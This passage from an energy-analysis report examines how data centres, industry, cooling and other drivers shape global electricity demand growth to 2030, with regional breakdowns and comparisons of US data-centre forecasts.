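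Data centres also reserve more grid capacity than they use. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, found that very large sites used an average of 75% of their connection capacity, while smaller ones that rent out space used 57%. At those rates, 460 TWh of extra consumption would take up 70–92 GW of connections (own calculation). This is still less than the load from any other driver in the table.

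In the Stated Policies Scenario of the IEA's 2025 *Outlook*, peak demand rises by around 40% by 2035, also largely because of cooling, according to IIR.

### Concentration and speed

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity but as much as 20–30% in the states, cities and regions where they cluster. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 megawatts (MW) of combined capacity within a radius of 100 km. Clusters hold around 60% of the world's data-centre capacity, and this share will exceed 65% when the sites now under construction open (p. 35).

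A single large site can need as much electricity as a city. The IEA studied 21 large AI data centres in the United States with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. Once complete, each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households. All but two are within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people, so they will add to demand in areas where it is already high. The same amount of new demand from air conditioners or electric cars would normally be spread across many local grids.

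In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak load. The grid operator responded with a temporary limit of 1.2 GW. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

According to *Electricity 2026*, new grid infrastructure takes 5–15 years to plan, permit and build (p. 46), far longer than a data centre. Vehicle charging stations take only 1–2 years, so they can also be ready before the grid is, but most are far smaller than data centres. The IEA estimates that grid congestion could delay a fifth of planned data centres worldwide.

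AI data centres can also change their load quickly, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Figures for annual consumption and peak load don't show these swings. In one case, the load of a block used for AI training rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the type common at data centres takes around five minutes to reach full output after starting. The swings can disturb the voltage on the local grid unless batteries or other equipment smooth them.

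### What is waiting in connection queues

More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA. Most of them would supply or store electricity:

- at least 1,700 GW of renewable power projects
- more than 600 GW of battery storage
- at least 150 GW of data centres (p. 49).

Data centres make up only about 6% of the 2,500 GW total (a calculation). Other large users, such as factories and charging sites, are also waiting for grid connections, but the IEA gives no figure for them. The total does not measure unmet demand, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of data centres would use.

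The figures cover only projects at an advanced stage, but even these may be more than companies will need. If all 150 GW of data centres opened and used an average of 57–75% of their connection capacity, they would consume 750–990 TWh a year, about twice the growth the IEA expects by 2030.

Queues that include early requests are even less reliable, because they contain more duplicate applications and stalled projects. The IEA found that only around 20% of data-centre requests to US utilities go ahead in the short to medium term. In Australia, the consultancy Oxford Economics expects 8 GW of the 44 GW requested to open.

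Fees can help grid operators identify weak connection applications. After Amprion, a German grid operator, introduced a €50,000 processing fee, it reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. Some regulators also now give priority to projects that are ready to build, instead of serving applicants in the order they apply.

### Non-firm connections

With a traditional, firm connection, a customer can use its full capacity whenever the grid is working normally. A non-firm connection lets the operator limit that use when the grid is congested. In return, the customer usually gets connected sooner and may pay lower charges.

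Non-firm connections work because grids have spare capacity outside peak hours. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and its existing customers use 950 MW at the peak but no more than 800 MW for 99% of the year. A new 200 MW data centre would need an upgrade to get a firm connection. With a non-firm connection, it could run at full power for 99% of the year and cut its use to as little as 50 MW in the remaining hours.

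The IEA estimates that non-firm connections could make room for 750–900 GW of the projects now in queues. These projects include power stations and batteries, and the IEA doesn't say how much of the capacity would go to data centres. A share equal to their 6% of the queue would be 45–54 GW (our calculation). The IEA's estimate is rough because it is scaled up from public statements by countries that already use non-firm contracts, and the IEA did not check limits such as voltage or the capacity of individual substations.

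Another 450–700 GW could come from upgrades to existing lines. For example, sensors can show when cool or windy weather allows a line to carry more power safely. They typically provide 20–30% more capacity for around 90% of the year and take only 1–2 years to install.

By April 2025, projects totalling more than 70 GW had applied for non-firm grid contracts in the Netherlands. One type guarantees full capacity 85% of the time, and discounts on grid tariffs can reach 50%. TenneT, the national grid operator, expects the new rules to free up only 9 GW, so most applicants will presumably have to keep waiting.

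A limit that applies for 15% of the year could affect a data centre for more than 1,300 hours. The IEA's research suggests that far fewer hours would be enough in most places. If data centres could reduce their demand for 0.1–1% of the year, or about 9–88 hours, existing power systems would have room for all the new capacity the IEA projects to 2035 (April study, p. 75). That result is for whole electricity systems, so a crowded cluster might need longer or more frequent cuts.

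The main drawback for customers is uncertainty. Operators don't usually compensate them for the cuts, and some, including the UK's National Grid, cut the newest customers first. A company that has spent billions on AI chips will accept these terms only if the cuts are rare or it has its own backup power.

### How far each driver can shift its demand

The IEA's *The Value of Demand Flexibility* (2025) defines demand flexibility as customers' ability to change when or how much electricity they use to help balance the power system. Customers worldwide provide only around 100 GW of it through organised programmes and tariffs. Factories provide about 75 GW, buildings about 30 GW and transport less than 5 GW (*Electricity 2026*, pp. 74–75).

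Factories lead partly because one contract with a large plant can deliver as much as thousands of households. They can delay a batch, let a furnace cool slightly or run compressors earlier, but they lose output if an interruption lasts too long. In Abu Dhabi, a 2024 pilot with large industrial and commercial customers cut peak demand by an average of 106 MW and by as much as 210 MW. Much of the potential remains unused. Aluminium production alone contributes around 160 GW to peak loads, and only a small share of that participates in such programmes.

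Utilities can cut air conditioners' electricity demand substantially, but only briefly. They can switch compressors off for a few minutes or raise the temperature setting slightly before people notice. In eight European countries, software that controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings has made 2 GW of demand flexible, which works out to about 8 kW per building.

Programmes that rely on households to act cover all home appliances but have had mixed results. In Québec, where demand peaks in winter, tariffs and credits that reward lower use at peak times grew from 20,000 customers to about 340,000 in five years. The reduction per event grew from 16 to 330 MW, or roughly 1 kW per customer. The UK's national scheme had 2.6 million participants in the winter of 2023/24 but saved only 3.7 GWh, or 1.4 kWh each. The following winter, participants delivered 72% of what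 the grid operator had bought. The per-customer and per-participant figures and the 72% are calculated.

Vehicle charging should be the easiest load to move, because most cars are parked for many hours and drivers only need a charged battery by morning. In the example above, moving charging from early evening to night cut the peak by 0.91 GW without reducing anyone's driving. The figure for transport is very low today because the fleet is young and few drivers use chargers that respond to prices or grid signals. Tariffs are beginning to change. In January 2026, the Australian government announced that retailers in three regions would have to offer at least three hours of free electricity around midday from July, when solar output is high. However, a single cheap period can create a new peak if every car starts charging at once.

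Data centres can reduce their draw from the grid by using their own batteries or generators, by cooling less for a short time, or by delaying computing or moving it to another site. Delaying or moving computing is the hardest. Companies that rent out data-centre space often can't see what their customers' servers are doing, and contracts may impose heavy penalties for interruptions. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI computing, so leaving expensive chips idle usually costs more than the saved power is worth. The IEA therefore expects faster grid connections to be a better incentive than payments (p. 76).

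Several pilot projects are testing flexible data centres, but the IEA reports no results comparable to those from factories and homes. For now, batteries provide flexibility more dependably than delaying computing tasks does. The IEA projects that data centres will have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025, in addition to the short-term backup they already use.

### On-site gas generation

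The IEA projects that data centres will have around 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States, as developers try to avoid the queue for grid connections.

This capacity can supply only 9–20 GW of data-centre demand, because developers have to build more turbines than they need at any one time. A turbine is typically available for 85–95% of the year, while data-centre operators want power for at least 99.999% of it. A 1 GW site without a grid connection therefore needs roughly 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines. Even then, a fault in the site's gas pipeline could stop all the turbines at once.

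Spare turbines make on-site power expensive. At 85% availability, it costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid electricity (April study, p. 54). Developers accept the extra cost because a delay can be more expensive, but turbine shortages may cancel out the time saved.

The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned on-site power projects and found that three-quarters had not started construction by February 2026. In Tennessee, the largest data centre to use on-site generation as its main source of power started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines, then scaled them down after it got a 150 MW grid connection. Many other developers see their turbines as temporary.

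### When new load raises or lowers prices

New demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Building and financing power stations and grids accounts for around 40–60% of the cost of an electricity system, and these costs change little with the amount of electricity sold.

Suppose a region has fixed costs of $6 billion a year and sells 100 TWh of electricity a year, so customers pay $60 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. New data centres then buy another 10 TWh a year. If existing plants and lines can supply it, the charge falls to about $55 per megawatt-hour. If the region needs new plants and lines, the charge rises above $60 only if they add more than $600 million a year to fixed costs. At $1 billion a year, it would be about $64.

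According to the IEA, prices are more likely to fall where a system has spare capacity and the new load is steady and predictable. Large, well-connected grids can absorb it most easily. Prices are more likely to rise where supply is already tight, where data centres cluster behind congested lines, or where they arrive faster than new capacity. Utilities may also build too much if developers reserve connections but use only part of them, and other customers can end up paying for the unused capacity.

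Between 2019 and 2024, retail electricity prices had no clear relationship with demand growth across the US states, European countries and Asian economies that the IEA compared (p. 68). This is weak evidence that data centres do not raise prices, because fuel prices and taxes also changed a great deal over those years, and averages for a whole state or country can hide increases near a cluster of data centres.

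PJM runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States that includes Virginia's data centres. It holds auctions to pay power stations for being available, and prices in successive auctions have reached the regulatory maximum. The market's independent monitor named expected data centre growth as a key cause, although connection delays and new rules for gas plants also reduced supply. In Texas, by contrast, prices in March 2026 for electricity to be delivered up to 2030 were fairly flat. Traders there seem either to expect new solar, wind and battery projects to keep pace with demand or to doubt that developers will build all the data centres they have announced.

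On-site generation doesn't always protect other customers. If a data centre buys the output of an existing power station next door, the rest of the grid loses that supply. If it builds its own plant and uses the grid less, it may contribute less to the cost of the network.

Flexible data centres put less pressure on prices because they can use spare capacity for most of the year and need less new investment to meet peak demand. Researchers at Duke University calculated that shifting or reducing demand could free up at least 76 GW on the US grid, about 10% of its peak (reported in World Economic Forum, 2025). That is more than the 58–70 GW that data centres add worldwide by 2030, but the spare capacity would have to be where companies want to build.

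## How growth is divided between emerging and advanced economies

Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030 and advanced economies for about 20%, according to the IEA (p. 8). Over the past decade, the split was 95% to 5%. Almost all of this shift comes from a fall in China's share of the growth, as the share of the other emerging economies barely changes.

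### Growth by region

The IEA publishes demand figures for China, the United States, the EU and six world regions (p. 216), but it doesn't total them for emerging and advanced economies. The table assigns exactly 80% of total growth to emerging economies and 20% to advanced economies. The figure for Southeast Asia is based on its 11% share of growth in Asia Pacific (p. 129), and the two "other" rows are the remainders. All the increases and shares are calculated except India's 570 TWh.

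| Economy or region | Use in 2025 | Average growth a year | Increase 2025–2030 | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,639 TWh | 4.9% | 2,611 TWh | 48% |
| India | about 1,570 TWh | 6.4% | over 570 TWh | 11% |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,400 TWh | 5.3% | about 420 TWh | 8% |
| Africa | 801 TWh | 3.9% | 167 TWh | 3% |
| Other emerging | – | – | about 550 TWh | 10% |
| **All emerging** | – | – | **about 4,320 TWh** | **80%** |
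| United States | 4,231 TWh | 1.9% | 426 TWh | 8% |
| European Union | 2,492 TWh | 2.3% | 295 TWh | 5% |
| Other advanced | – | – | about 360 TWh | 7% |
| **All advanced** | – | – | **about 1,080 TWh** | **20%** |

The "other" rows are the least certain. For example, if emerging economies' exact share is 79%, 54 TWh moves from the row for other emerging economies to the row for other advanced economies.

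Demand grows fastest in India, but China, which already uses six times as much electricity, adds more than four times as much demand. Demand grows twice as fast in Africa as in the United States, but Africa adds less than half as many terawatt-hours.

### Which countries count as advanced

The IEA defines advanced economies as the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania (p. 222). It classes all other countries as emerging. Some of these classifications are surprising. Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Türkiye count as advanced, while Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates count as emerging.

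Counting Mexico, Türkiye, Chile and Colombia as emerging rather than advanced economies would change the split only slightly, from 80/20 to about 82/18. Demand grows by about 1.9% a year in Mexico, 2.6% in Türkiye and just over 3% in Chile. This estimate assumes that Mexico and Türkiye each use about 350 TWh a year, that Chile and Colombia each use about 85 TWh, and that Colombia's demand grows as fast as Chile's. Together, the four countries would then add roughly 110 TWh by 2030.

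Counting the rich Gulf states as advanced economies would cancel this out. Saudi Arabia accounts for almost a third of the Middle East's growth, and the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar and Oman account for another 29% (p. 195). Together, the five countries add about 120 TWh (own calculation).

China makes up about three-fifths of the total for emerging economies, so the next table shows it separately. The IEA gives the shares for China and advanced economies in 2024 and 2025, and the share for advanced economies over the past decade. The other shares and the yearly increases in brackets are this report's calculations.

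| Period | World growth a year | China | Other emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | 700 TWh | 64% (450 TWh) | 31% (215 TWh) | 5% (35 TWh) |
| 2024 | 1,150 TWh | 52% (600 TWh) | 31% (360 TWh) | 17% (195 TWh) |
| 2025 | 810 TWh | 58% (470 TWh) | 22% (180 TWh) | almost 20% (160 TWh) |
| 2025–2030 | 1,080 TWh | 48% (520 TWh) | 32% (340 TWh) | about 20% (215 TWh) |

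Emerging economies account for most of the forecast growth in electricity demand, and much of that comes from China. Outside China, advanced economies account for nearly 40% of the growth. China is forecast to add more demand each year than it did in the past decade, but growth speeds up much more in the rest of the world.

In its previous edition, published in 2025, the IEA forecast that emerging economies would account for 85% of demand growth to 2027, according to Saur Energy. It expected demand in China to grow by 6% a year, compared with 4.9% in the new forecast. If China grew by 6% a year to 2030 and nothing else changed, the emerging economies' share would be about 82%, so the lower forecast for China explains roughly two points of the five-point fall from 85% to 80%. The rest reflects faster growth in advanced economies, the longer forecast period or the new definition of demand.

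### Why the advanced economies' share has risen

Electricity demand in advanced economies hardly grew for 15 years, which the IEA attributes to efficiency improvements and industrial restructuring. Their economies kept growing, so they used less and less electricity per unit of output. For example, an economy that grows by 1.5% a year for 15 years without using more electricity ends up using 20% less per unit of output. Part of such a saving comes from more efficient lamps, appliances and motors, and the rest comes from restructuring, as energy-intensive factories close or move abroad and services make up more of the economy.

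Electrification did little to offset this. Electricity's share of final energy use stayed just above 20% in the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand (pp. 23–24), so not many users there were replacing fuel with electricity.

Electricity demand in advanced economies was roughly static between 2015 and 2020, and they contributed 10% of world demand growth between 2020 and 2025. Comparing the two periods exaggerates the change, because demand was unusually low in the pandemic year 2020, which ends the first period and begins the second. Advanced economies' share of growth reached 17% in 2024 and almost 20% in 2025.

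Efficiency gains continue, but new uses of electricity now add more demand than efficiency saves. These uses include data centres, electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps, as well as new factories such as the large semiconductor plants in South Korea. In Japan, the IEA expects household demand to fall by 0.6% a year to 2030, while commercial and industrial demand grows by 1.8% (p. 138). Canada's demand was flat for a decade, but the IEA now expects it to grow by 1.3% a year because of data centres and the electrification of heating and transport.

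The rise in advanced economies' share of demand growth from 17% to almost 20% is weaker evidence of a turning point than it looks. These economies added about 195 TWh in 2024 but only 160 TWh in 2025. Their share rose because growth elsewhere fell more sharply, especially in India and Southeast Asia, where the weather was mild. If demand had grown at its forecast average rates of 6.4% in India and 5.3% in Southeast Asia, the advanced economies' share in 2025 would again have been about 17% (own calculation).

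A cold winter also raised demand in some advanced economies. The United States and Canada both needed roughly 10% more heating than in 2024, measured in heating degree days. EU demand grew by 0.9%, but the IEA estimates that it would have grown by about 0.6% with the same weather as in 2024 (p. 170).

Advanced economies are forecast to add about 215 TWh of electricity demand a year to 2030, 55 TWh more than in 2025. Global growth also speeds up, so their share of it stays at 20%. The yearly increase rises from 23 to 59 TWh in the EU and from about 50 to 70 TWh in the other advanced economies outside the United States, where it slips from 89 to 85 TWh.

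The forecast for advanced economies depends heavily on Europe, where the IEA assumes a moderate industrial recovery. EU industry's electricity use fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, after energy prices soared, and has recovered little since. The IEA doesn't expect total EU demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028. If demand grew at an even pace, about 115 TWh of the EU's forecast 295 TWh of growth would come in 2026 and 2027 and would only replace demand lost since 2021. If EU demand instead kept growing by 0.9% a year, it would add about 115 TWh over the whole forecast period, and the advanced economies' share of world growth would fall to about 17% (both calculated).

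### India, Southeast Asia and Africa

Electricity demand growth in emerging economies outside China has to speed up even more than in advanced economies, from 180 TWh in 2025 to an average of 340 TWh a year. Much of this is a return to normal after a mild year, since demand in these economies grew by about 360 TWh in 2024.

India contributes the most. The IEA gives shares for most parts of India's demand growth, and the remaining shares and the terawatt-hours in the table are calculated.

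| Part of Indian demand | Growth 2020–2025 | Growth 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 36% (155 TWh) | 33% (190 TWh) |
| Cooling | 15% (65 TWh) | over 20% (over 115 TWh) |
| Rest of buildings | 35% (150 TWh) | about 27% (about 150 TWh) |
| Agriculture and transport | 14% (60 TWh) | about 20% (about 115 TWh) |
| Total | close to 430 TWh | over 570 TWh |

In India, agriculture and transport add almost as much electricity demand as cooling, nearly twice their earlier contribution, as farmers install electric irrigation pumps and the country electrifies more of its transport. The IEA's worldwide chart has no separate category for agriculture and presumably includes it under "other".

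Electricity demand from India's data centres grew by close to 50% in 2025 (p. 31), a rate similar to that of AI-focused data centres worldwide. However, factories, air conditioners and pumps still contribute far more to India's forecast demand growth. The IEA's chart for India doesn't show data centres separately, so they fall within the rest of buildings.

Indonesia accounts for 38% of Southeast Asia's growth and Viet Nam for 26% (p. 143), or about 160 and 110 TWh respectively. Indonesia alone adds as much demand as China's data centres do. Its growth is fairly steady, at 6.7% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year to 2030. Viet Nam's growth fell from 12.6% in 2024 to just under 3% in 2025, and Thailand's demand shrank by just over 4%. The regional forecast of 5.3% a year assumes that both recover.

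Africa differs from the other regions because many of its power systems can't supply all the electricity customers want. The IEA measures consumption, so its figures exclude this unmet demand. When supply improves, measured demand rises even if customers' needs stay the same.

South Africa, which uses a quarter of the continent's electricity, shows how large this effect can be. For years, its state utility, Eskom, cut off customers in turn when it was short of power, a practice known as load shedding. The cuts fell from 4,126 GWh in 2024 to 749 GWh in the first half of 2025 (p. 205), and Eskom's customers then had long periods without cuts. South African consumption rose by just over 2% in 2025, or about 4 TWh. The 3.4 TWh drop in load shedding could account for most of that increase.

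The IEA also cites South Africa's better electricity supply as a reason Africa's demand growth rose from 4% in 2024 to 5.2% in 2025. The better supply can explain only part of the faster growth, because South Africa contributed about 4 TWh of the continent's 40 TWh increase in demand (calculated).

### Consumption per person

Comparing economies by demand per person gives a very different result from comparing them by total growth. All values in the table are in kilowatt-hours (kWh) and are calculated from the IEA's demand figures, the estimates above for India and Southeast Asia, and rounded current populations.

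| Economy or region | Use per person in 2025 | Increase to 2030 per current resident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,200 kWh | 1,230 kWh |
| China | 6,800 kWh | 1,840 kWh |
| European Union | 5,500 kWh | 660 kWh |
| Southeast Asia | 2,000 kWh | 600 kWh |
| India | 1,070 kWh | 390 kWh |
| Africa | 520 kWh | 110 kWh |

In the five years to 2030, electricity demand grows more than three times as fast in India as in the United States in percentage terms, but US demand rises by more than three times as much per person. The increase per American is larger than the average Indian's total electricity use today.

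China's electricity consumption per person overtook the EU's in 2022, according to the IEA (p. 20), and is forecast to rise further by 2030. Chinese households still use less electricity on average than European ones, because industry takes about 60% of China's electricity and makes many goods for export. Comparing living standards by total use per person would therefore be misleading.

In many advanced economies, electricity use per person began to fall around 2009. The IEA expects the United States to pass its 2005 peak of 13,700 kWh by 2030 and the EU to pass its 2008 peak of 6,410 kWh. Its forecast of 4,657 TWh for US demand in 2030 would give 13,700 kWh each to only 340 million people, fewer than live there now, so it presumably uses a broader measure of consumption for the per-person figures than for the demand forecast.

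Electricity use per person has doubled in both India and Southeast Asia since 2009. In the Middle East, it was below the world average about three decades ago and is now almost as high as in the EU. In sub-Saharan Africa, it has stayed almost flat for 30 years, and around 600 million people there still lack reliable electricity.

Africa's electricity demand grows by 3.9% a year, but its population grows by more than 2%, so demand per person rises by less than 2% a year. Supplying the 600 million Africans without electricity with the continent's current average of 520 kWh per person would take about 310 TWh a year. That is nearly twice the growth the IEA forecasts for all of Africa, but only two-thirds of the growth it forecasts for data centres.

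Connecting people to the grid adds less demand at first than these averages suggest. Kenya plans to connect 5.1 million more households by 2030. If each used 500 kWh a year, they would add about 2.6 TWh of annual demand. Access can therefore expand rapidly while Africa remains a small part of world demand growth.

### How the split affects the ranking of drivers

Data centres account for a much larger share of electricity demand growth in advanced economies than in emerging ones. They add 460 TWh of demand worldwide, including about 210 TWh in the United States and 160 TWh in China. The remaining 90 TWh is in other countries of both groups, so data centres add 210–300 TWh in advanced economies and 160–250 TWh in emerging ones, depending on the split.

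Data centres make up 19–28% of demand growth in advanced economies but only 4–6% in emerging economies, so the worldwide average of 8.5% represents neither group well.

Industrial demand, by contrast, grows mainly in emerging economies. China and India alone add about 1,350 TWh, compared with about 50 TWh in the EU. Cooling demand also grows mainly in emerging economies. Growth in transport demand is more evenly spread relative to total growth, with at least 340 TWh in China and more than 100 TWh in the EU.

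Any change in the regional split therefore changes the ranking of drivers. Suppose data centres made up 5% of demand growth in emerging economies and 23% in advanced ones, which are values near the middle of the ranges above. If emerging economies contributed 95% of world growth, as they did over the past decade, data centres would account for about 6% of it. With the forecast emerging-economy share of 80%, data centres would account for 8.6%.

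New data centres are one reason why electricity demand in advanced economies is growing again, but electric vehicles, heat pumps, factories and Europe's recovery together contribute more. Without any growth in data centres, advanced economies would still account for 16–18% of the remaining growth in global demand, more than three times their share over the past decade.

A slump in Chinese industry would raise data centres' share of global electricity demand growth even if their own growth stayed the same. If China's total demand grew by 3.9% a year instead of 4.9%, global growth would be about 580 TWh lower, and data centres' share of it would rise from 8.5% to 9.6%.

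### The gas shock of 2026

The war in the Middle East affected countries very differently, depending on how much imported gas they burn and how much they can pay for it. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) travels by ship, so buyers in Asia and Europe compete for the same cargoes. When the war cut off supplies through the Strait of Hormuz, wealthier buyers could pay the higher price, switch to coal or use more renewable power. New export plants, mainly in North America, replaced part of the lost supply.

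The effect on wholesale electricity prices varied widely. In the second quarter of 2026, average prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, according to the IEA. They hardly changed in the United States, which produces its own gas. In India, where little electricity comes from LNG, they rose by less than 10%. Australian prices fell by about 45% because wind, solar and batteries reduced the need for gas-fired power in the evening.

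Pakistan and Bangladesh rely on imported LNG and are far more sensitive to its price. Both introduced fuel-saving measures, which reduced their electricity consumption. The IEA still expected EU demand to grow by 2% in 2026 despite the higher prices.

Pakistan's electricity consumption fell unevenly. Demand recovered in July, as The Express Tribune's *Power demand rebounds 7.1% in July* (2026) reported, while a surcharge that passes fuel costs on to customers reached its highest level in 25 months. By the end of August, a shortage of imported gas was causing evening power cuts, according to The Express Tribune's *RLNG crunch dims country after dark* (2026). Evening cuts are plausible because solar panels produce nothing after sunset and gas plants have to replace them.

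In October, Pakistan's power shortfall grew to more than 4,000 MW and distribution companies imposed longer cuts, according to IANS's *Pakistan’s load‑shedding intensifies as power shortfall crosses 4,000 MW* (2026). As in South Africa, the consumption figures do not include this unmet demand.

These cuts are serious for the people affected but too small to change how global demand growth is divided between emerging and advanced economies. Even a constant shortfall of 4 GW would reduce consumption by 35 TWh a year, about 3% of the world's yearly demand growth.

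The IEA's July forecasts for 2026 also imply a split close to the five-year one. They put demand growth at 5.5% in China, 7% in India and about 2% in both the United States and the EU. Based on the February demand figures for 2025, China would account for about 51% of the world's increase, India 11%, the United States 8% and the EU 5%.

China's electricity demand has since grown more slowly than the IEA expected, and India's has grown faster. The China Electricity Council forecasts growth of 4–4.5% for 2026, which would be roughly 120 TWh less than the IEA forecast. If India's demand grows by 9%, it will add about 30 TWh more than the IEA forecast. With both changes and the rest of the IEA's forecast unchanged, China's share of world demand growth in 2026 would fall to about 44%, but emerging economies' share would still be about 78%.

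## Data centres in four economies: the United States, the European Union, Japan and Malaysia

Data centres account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, but only 8.5% of growth worldwide. Their electricity use grows at about the same percentage rate in the US as it does globally. Their share of growth is higher in the US because they already use a larger share of the country's electricity and because other uses grow slowly there.

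The table uses calculated figures to show how data centres' share of growth follows from their starting share of consumption and the two growth rates. The US column starts from roughly 230 TWh of data-centre use in 2025, which is the sum of the 2024 level of about 185 TWh implied by the IEA's 2025 report and the roughly 45 TWh that data centres added in 2025.

| | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
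| Data centres' share of consumption in 2025 | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Growth in data centres' use, 2025–2030 | 91% | 95% |
| Growth in total demand, 2025–2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Data centres' share of growth | 49% | 8.5% |

US data centres start with a share of consumption three times as large, and total US demand grows about half as fast, so their share of demand growth is almost six times as large.

### What drives US growth

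The IEA expects US electricity demand to rise by more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Data centres account for about 210 TWh of this, which is close to half of the worldwide growth in data centre demand and 4% of the growth in world electricity demand (calculated).

*Electricity 2026* gives data centres' share of US electricity demand growth as "about 50%" (p. 18), "more than half" (p. 153) and "almost half" (p. 155). One percentage point of that growth is only 4.3 TWh, so the difference between 47% and 53% is about 26 TWh. "Almost half" fits the IEA's other figures best. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of worldwide data-centre growth, and subtracting China's 160 TWh from their combined increase leaves slightly under 210 TWh for the United States, or 49% of US demand growth.

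The other half, about 215 TWh, comes from several sources, for which the IEA gives no separate figures:

- **Buildings other than data centres.** Air conditioning and heat pumps cause most of this growth. A heat pump adds to electricity demand where it replaces a gas furnace, but reduces demand where it replaces an ordinary electric heater.
- **Industry.** Companies are moving some production back to the United States, and new semiconductor and battery plants are large loads.
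- **Electric vehicles.** The fleet is still growing, although the end of federal tax credits has weakened sales.

### US demand in 2025 and 2026

US electricity demand rose by 89 TWh in 2025, and data centres contributed around half of that, according to the IEA. Forecast growth from 2025 to 2030 is similar, averaging 85 TWh a year, including about 42 TWh from data centres (both figures calculated).

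The data-centre forecast looks cautious. In 2025, data centres added about 45 TWh of electricity demand in the United States and about 25 TWh in the rest of the world. In the forecast, the yearly increase falls slightly in the United States but doubles to about 50 TWh elsewhere.

Buildings, including data centres, accounted for 80% of growth in electricity demand in 2025. Homes and ordinary commercial buildings contributed about 30% of total growth, partly because cold weather increased heating. Heating won't increase every year, so the forecast requires industry, vehicles and air conditioning to add more if total growth is to stay at 85 TWh a year.

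Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 from the US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), support the IEA's total. In January, the EIA (2026) forecast that electricity use would grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. By October it expected 2.2% and 1.6%, as reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Both forecasts give growth of about 4% over the two years, as does the IEA's average rate.

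The latest forecast, in the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), is that US generation will rise from 4,425 TWh in 2025 to 4,595 TWh in 2027. The average increase is also 85 TWh a year, though generation includes electricity lost on the way to customers. The EIA attributes the growth in 2026 to commercial demand and a hot summer, and expects milder weather to reduce household use in 2027.

The EIA counts data centres in the commercial sector, whose consumption grew by 2.9% in 2025. The sector uses roughly 1,500 TWh a year, so this growth was a little over 40 TWh, about as much as the IEA attributes to data centres alone. Either consumption in shops, offices and other commercial buildings grew by almost nothing, or the IEA's estimate for data centres is slightly high.

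In the October forecast, growth in commercial consumption rises to 3.7% in 2026, then slows to 2.8% in 2027. Industrial consumption grew by only 0.7% in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027, according to Enerdata. The predicted acceleration in industry fits the IEA's view that new factories will be a major driver of demand growth, but most of it has yet to happen.

### Higher estimates for US data centres

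Other organisations have much higher forecasts than the IEA for US data centre electricity use in 2030. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), from the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that use will grow from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its scenarios on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans, and its range for 2030 is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

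| Estimate | US data-centre use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA (calculated) | about 440 TWh | 9% |
| Smith and colleagues, Reference Case | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521–843 TWh | 9.5–15.3% |
| EPRI, range of scenarios | about 390–800 TWh | 9–17% |

The IEA's figure is below the whole range in the Berkeley study, even though both start from IDC's data on server shipments. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips.

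Some of the study's assumptions probably make the estimate too high. IDC gives only worldwide totals for custom AI chips, such as those Google designs for its own data centres, and the Reference Case assigns all of them to the United States. Google rents out computing time on such chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan, so some are clearly elsewhere. With 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds, the estimate falls to 578 TWh. The study also doesn't model shortages of grid power or equipment, so it assumes that operators can run the servers they buy.

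Assumptions about idle power and utilisation matter even more. The Reference Case assumes that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle, and that those answering users' requests run at 20% utilisation in 2030. Raising both figures to 30% increases the total to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. Operators publish little about either figure.

The EIA's October forecast is more consistent with the IEA's estimate of data-centre growth than with Smith and colleagues'. It implies that the entire commercial sector's electricity use will grow by only about 100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. At the IEA's average pace, data centres would add 84 TWh in that time. They would add about 130 TWh if their use grew at a steady percentage rate from 192 TWh in 2024 to the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect in 2028. Growth could still speed up after 2027, and the commercial figures may miss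 some data centres that generate their own power.

In February, the EIA also modelled a case with faster growth in 2026 and 2027. It assumed growth rates 50% higher than the baseline in regions with many new data centres, and one percentage point higher elsewhere. A region with baseline growth of 2% would grow by 3% under either assumption.

The EIA's long-term projections are much lower than the Berkeley study's. In *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), servers alone use 446–818 TWh in 2050. The lower figure is about what the IEA expects US data centres to use in 2030, including cooling and other equipment. According to the American Public Power Association, the projections assume that the number of AI servers grows exponentially through at least 2040 while computing becomes more efficient. The EIA warns in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026)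 that such results are not predictions and that its baseline is not the most likely case.

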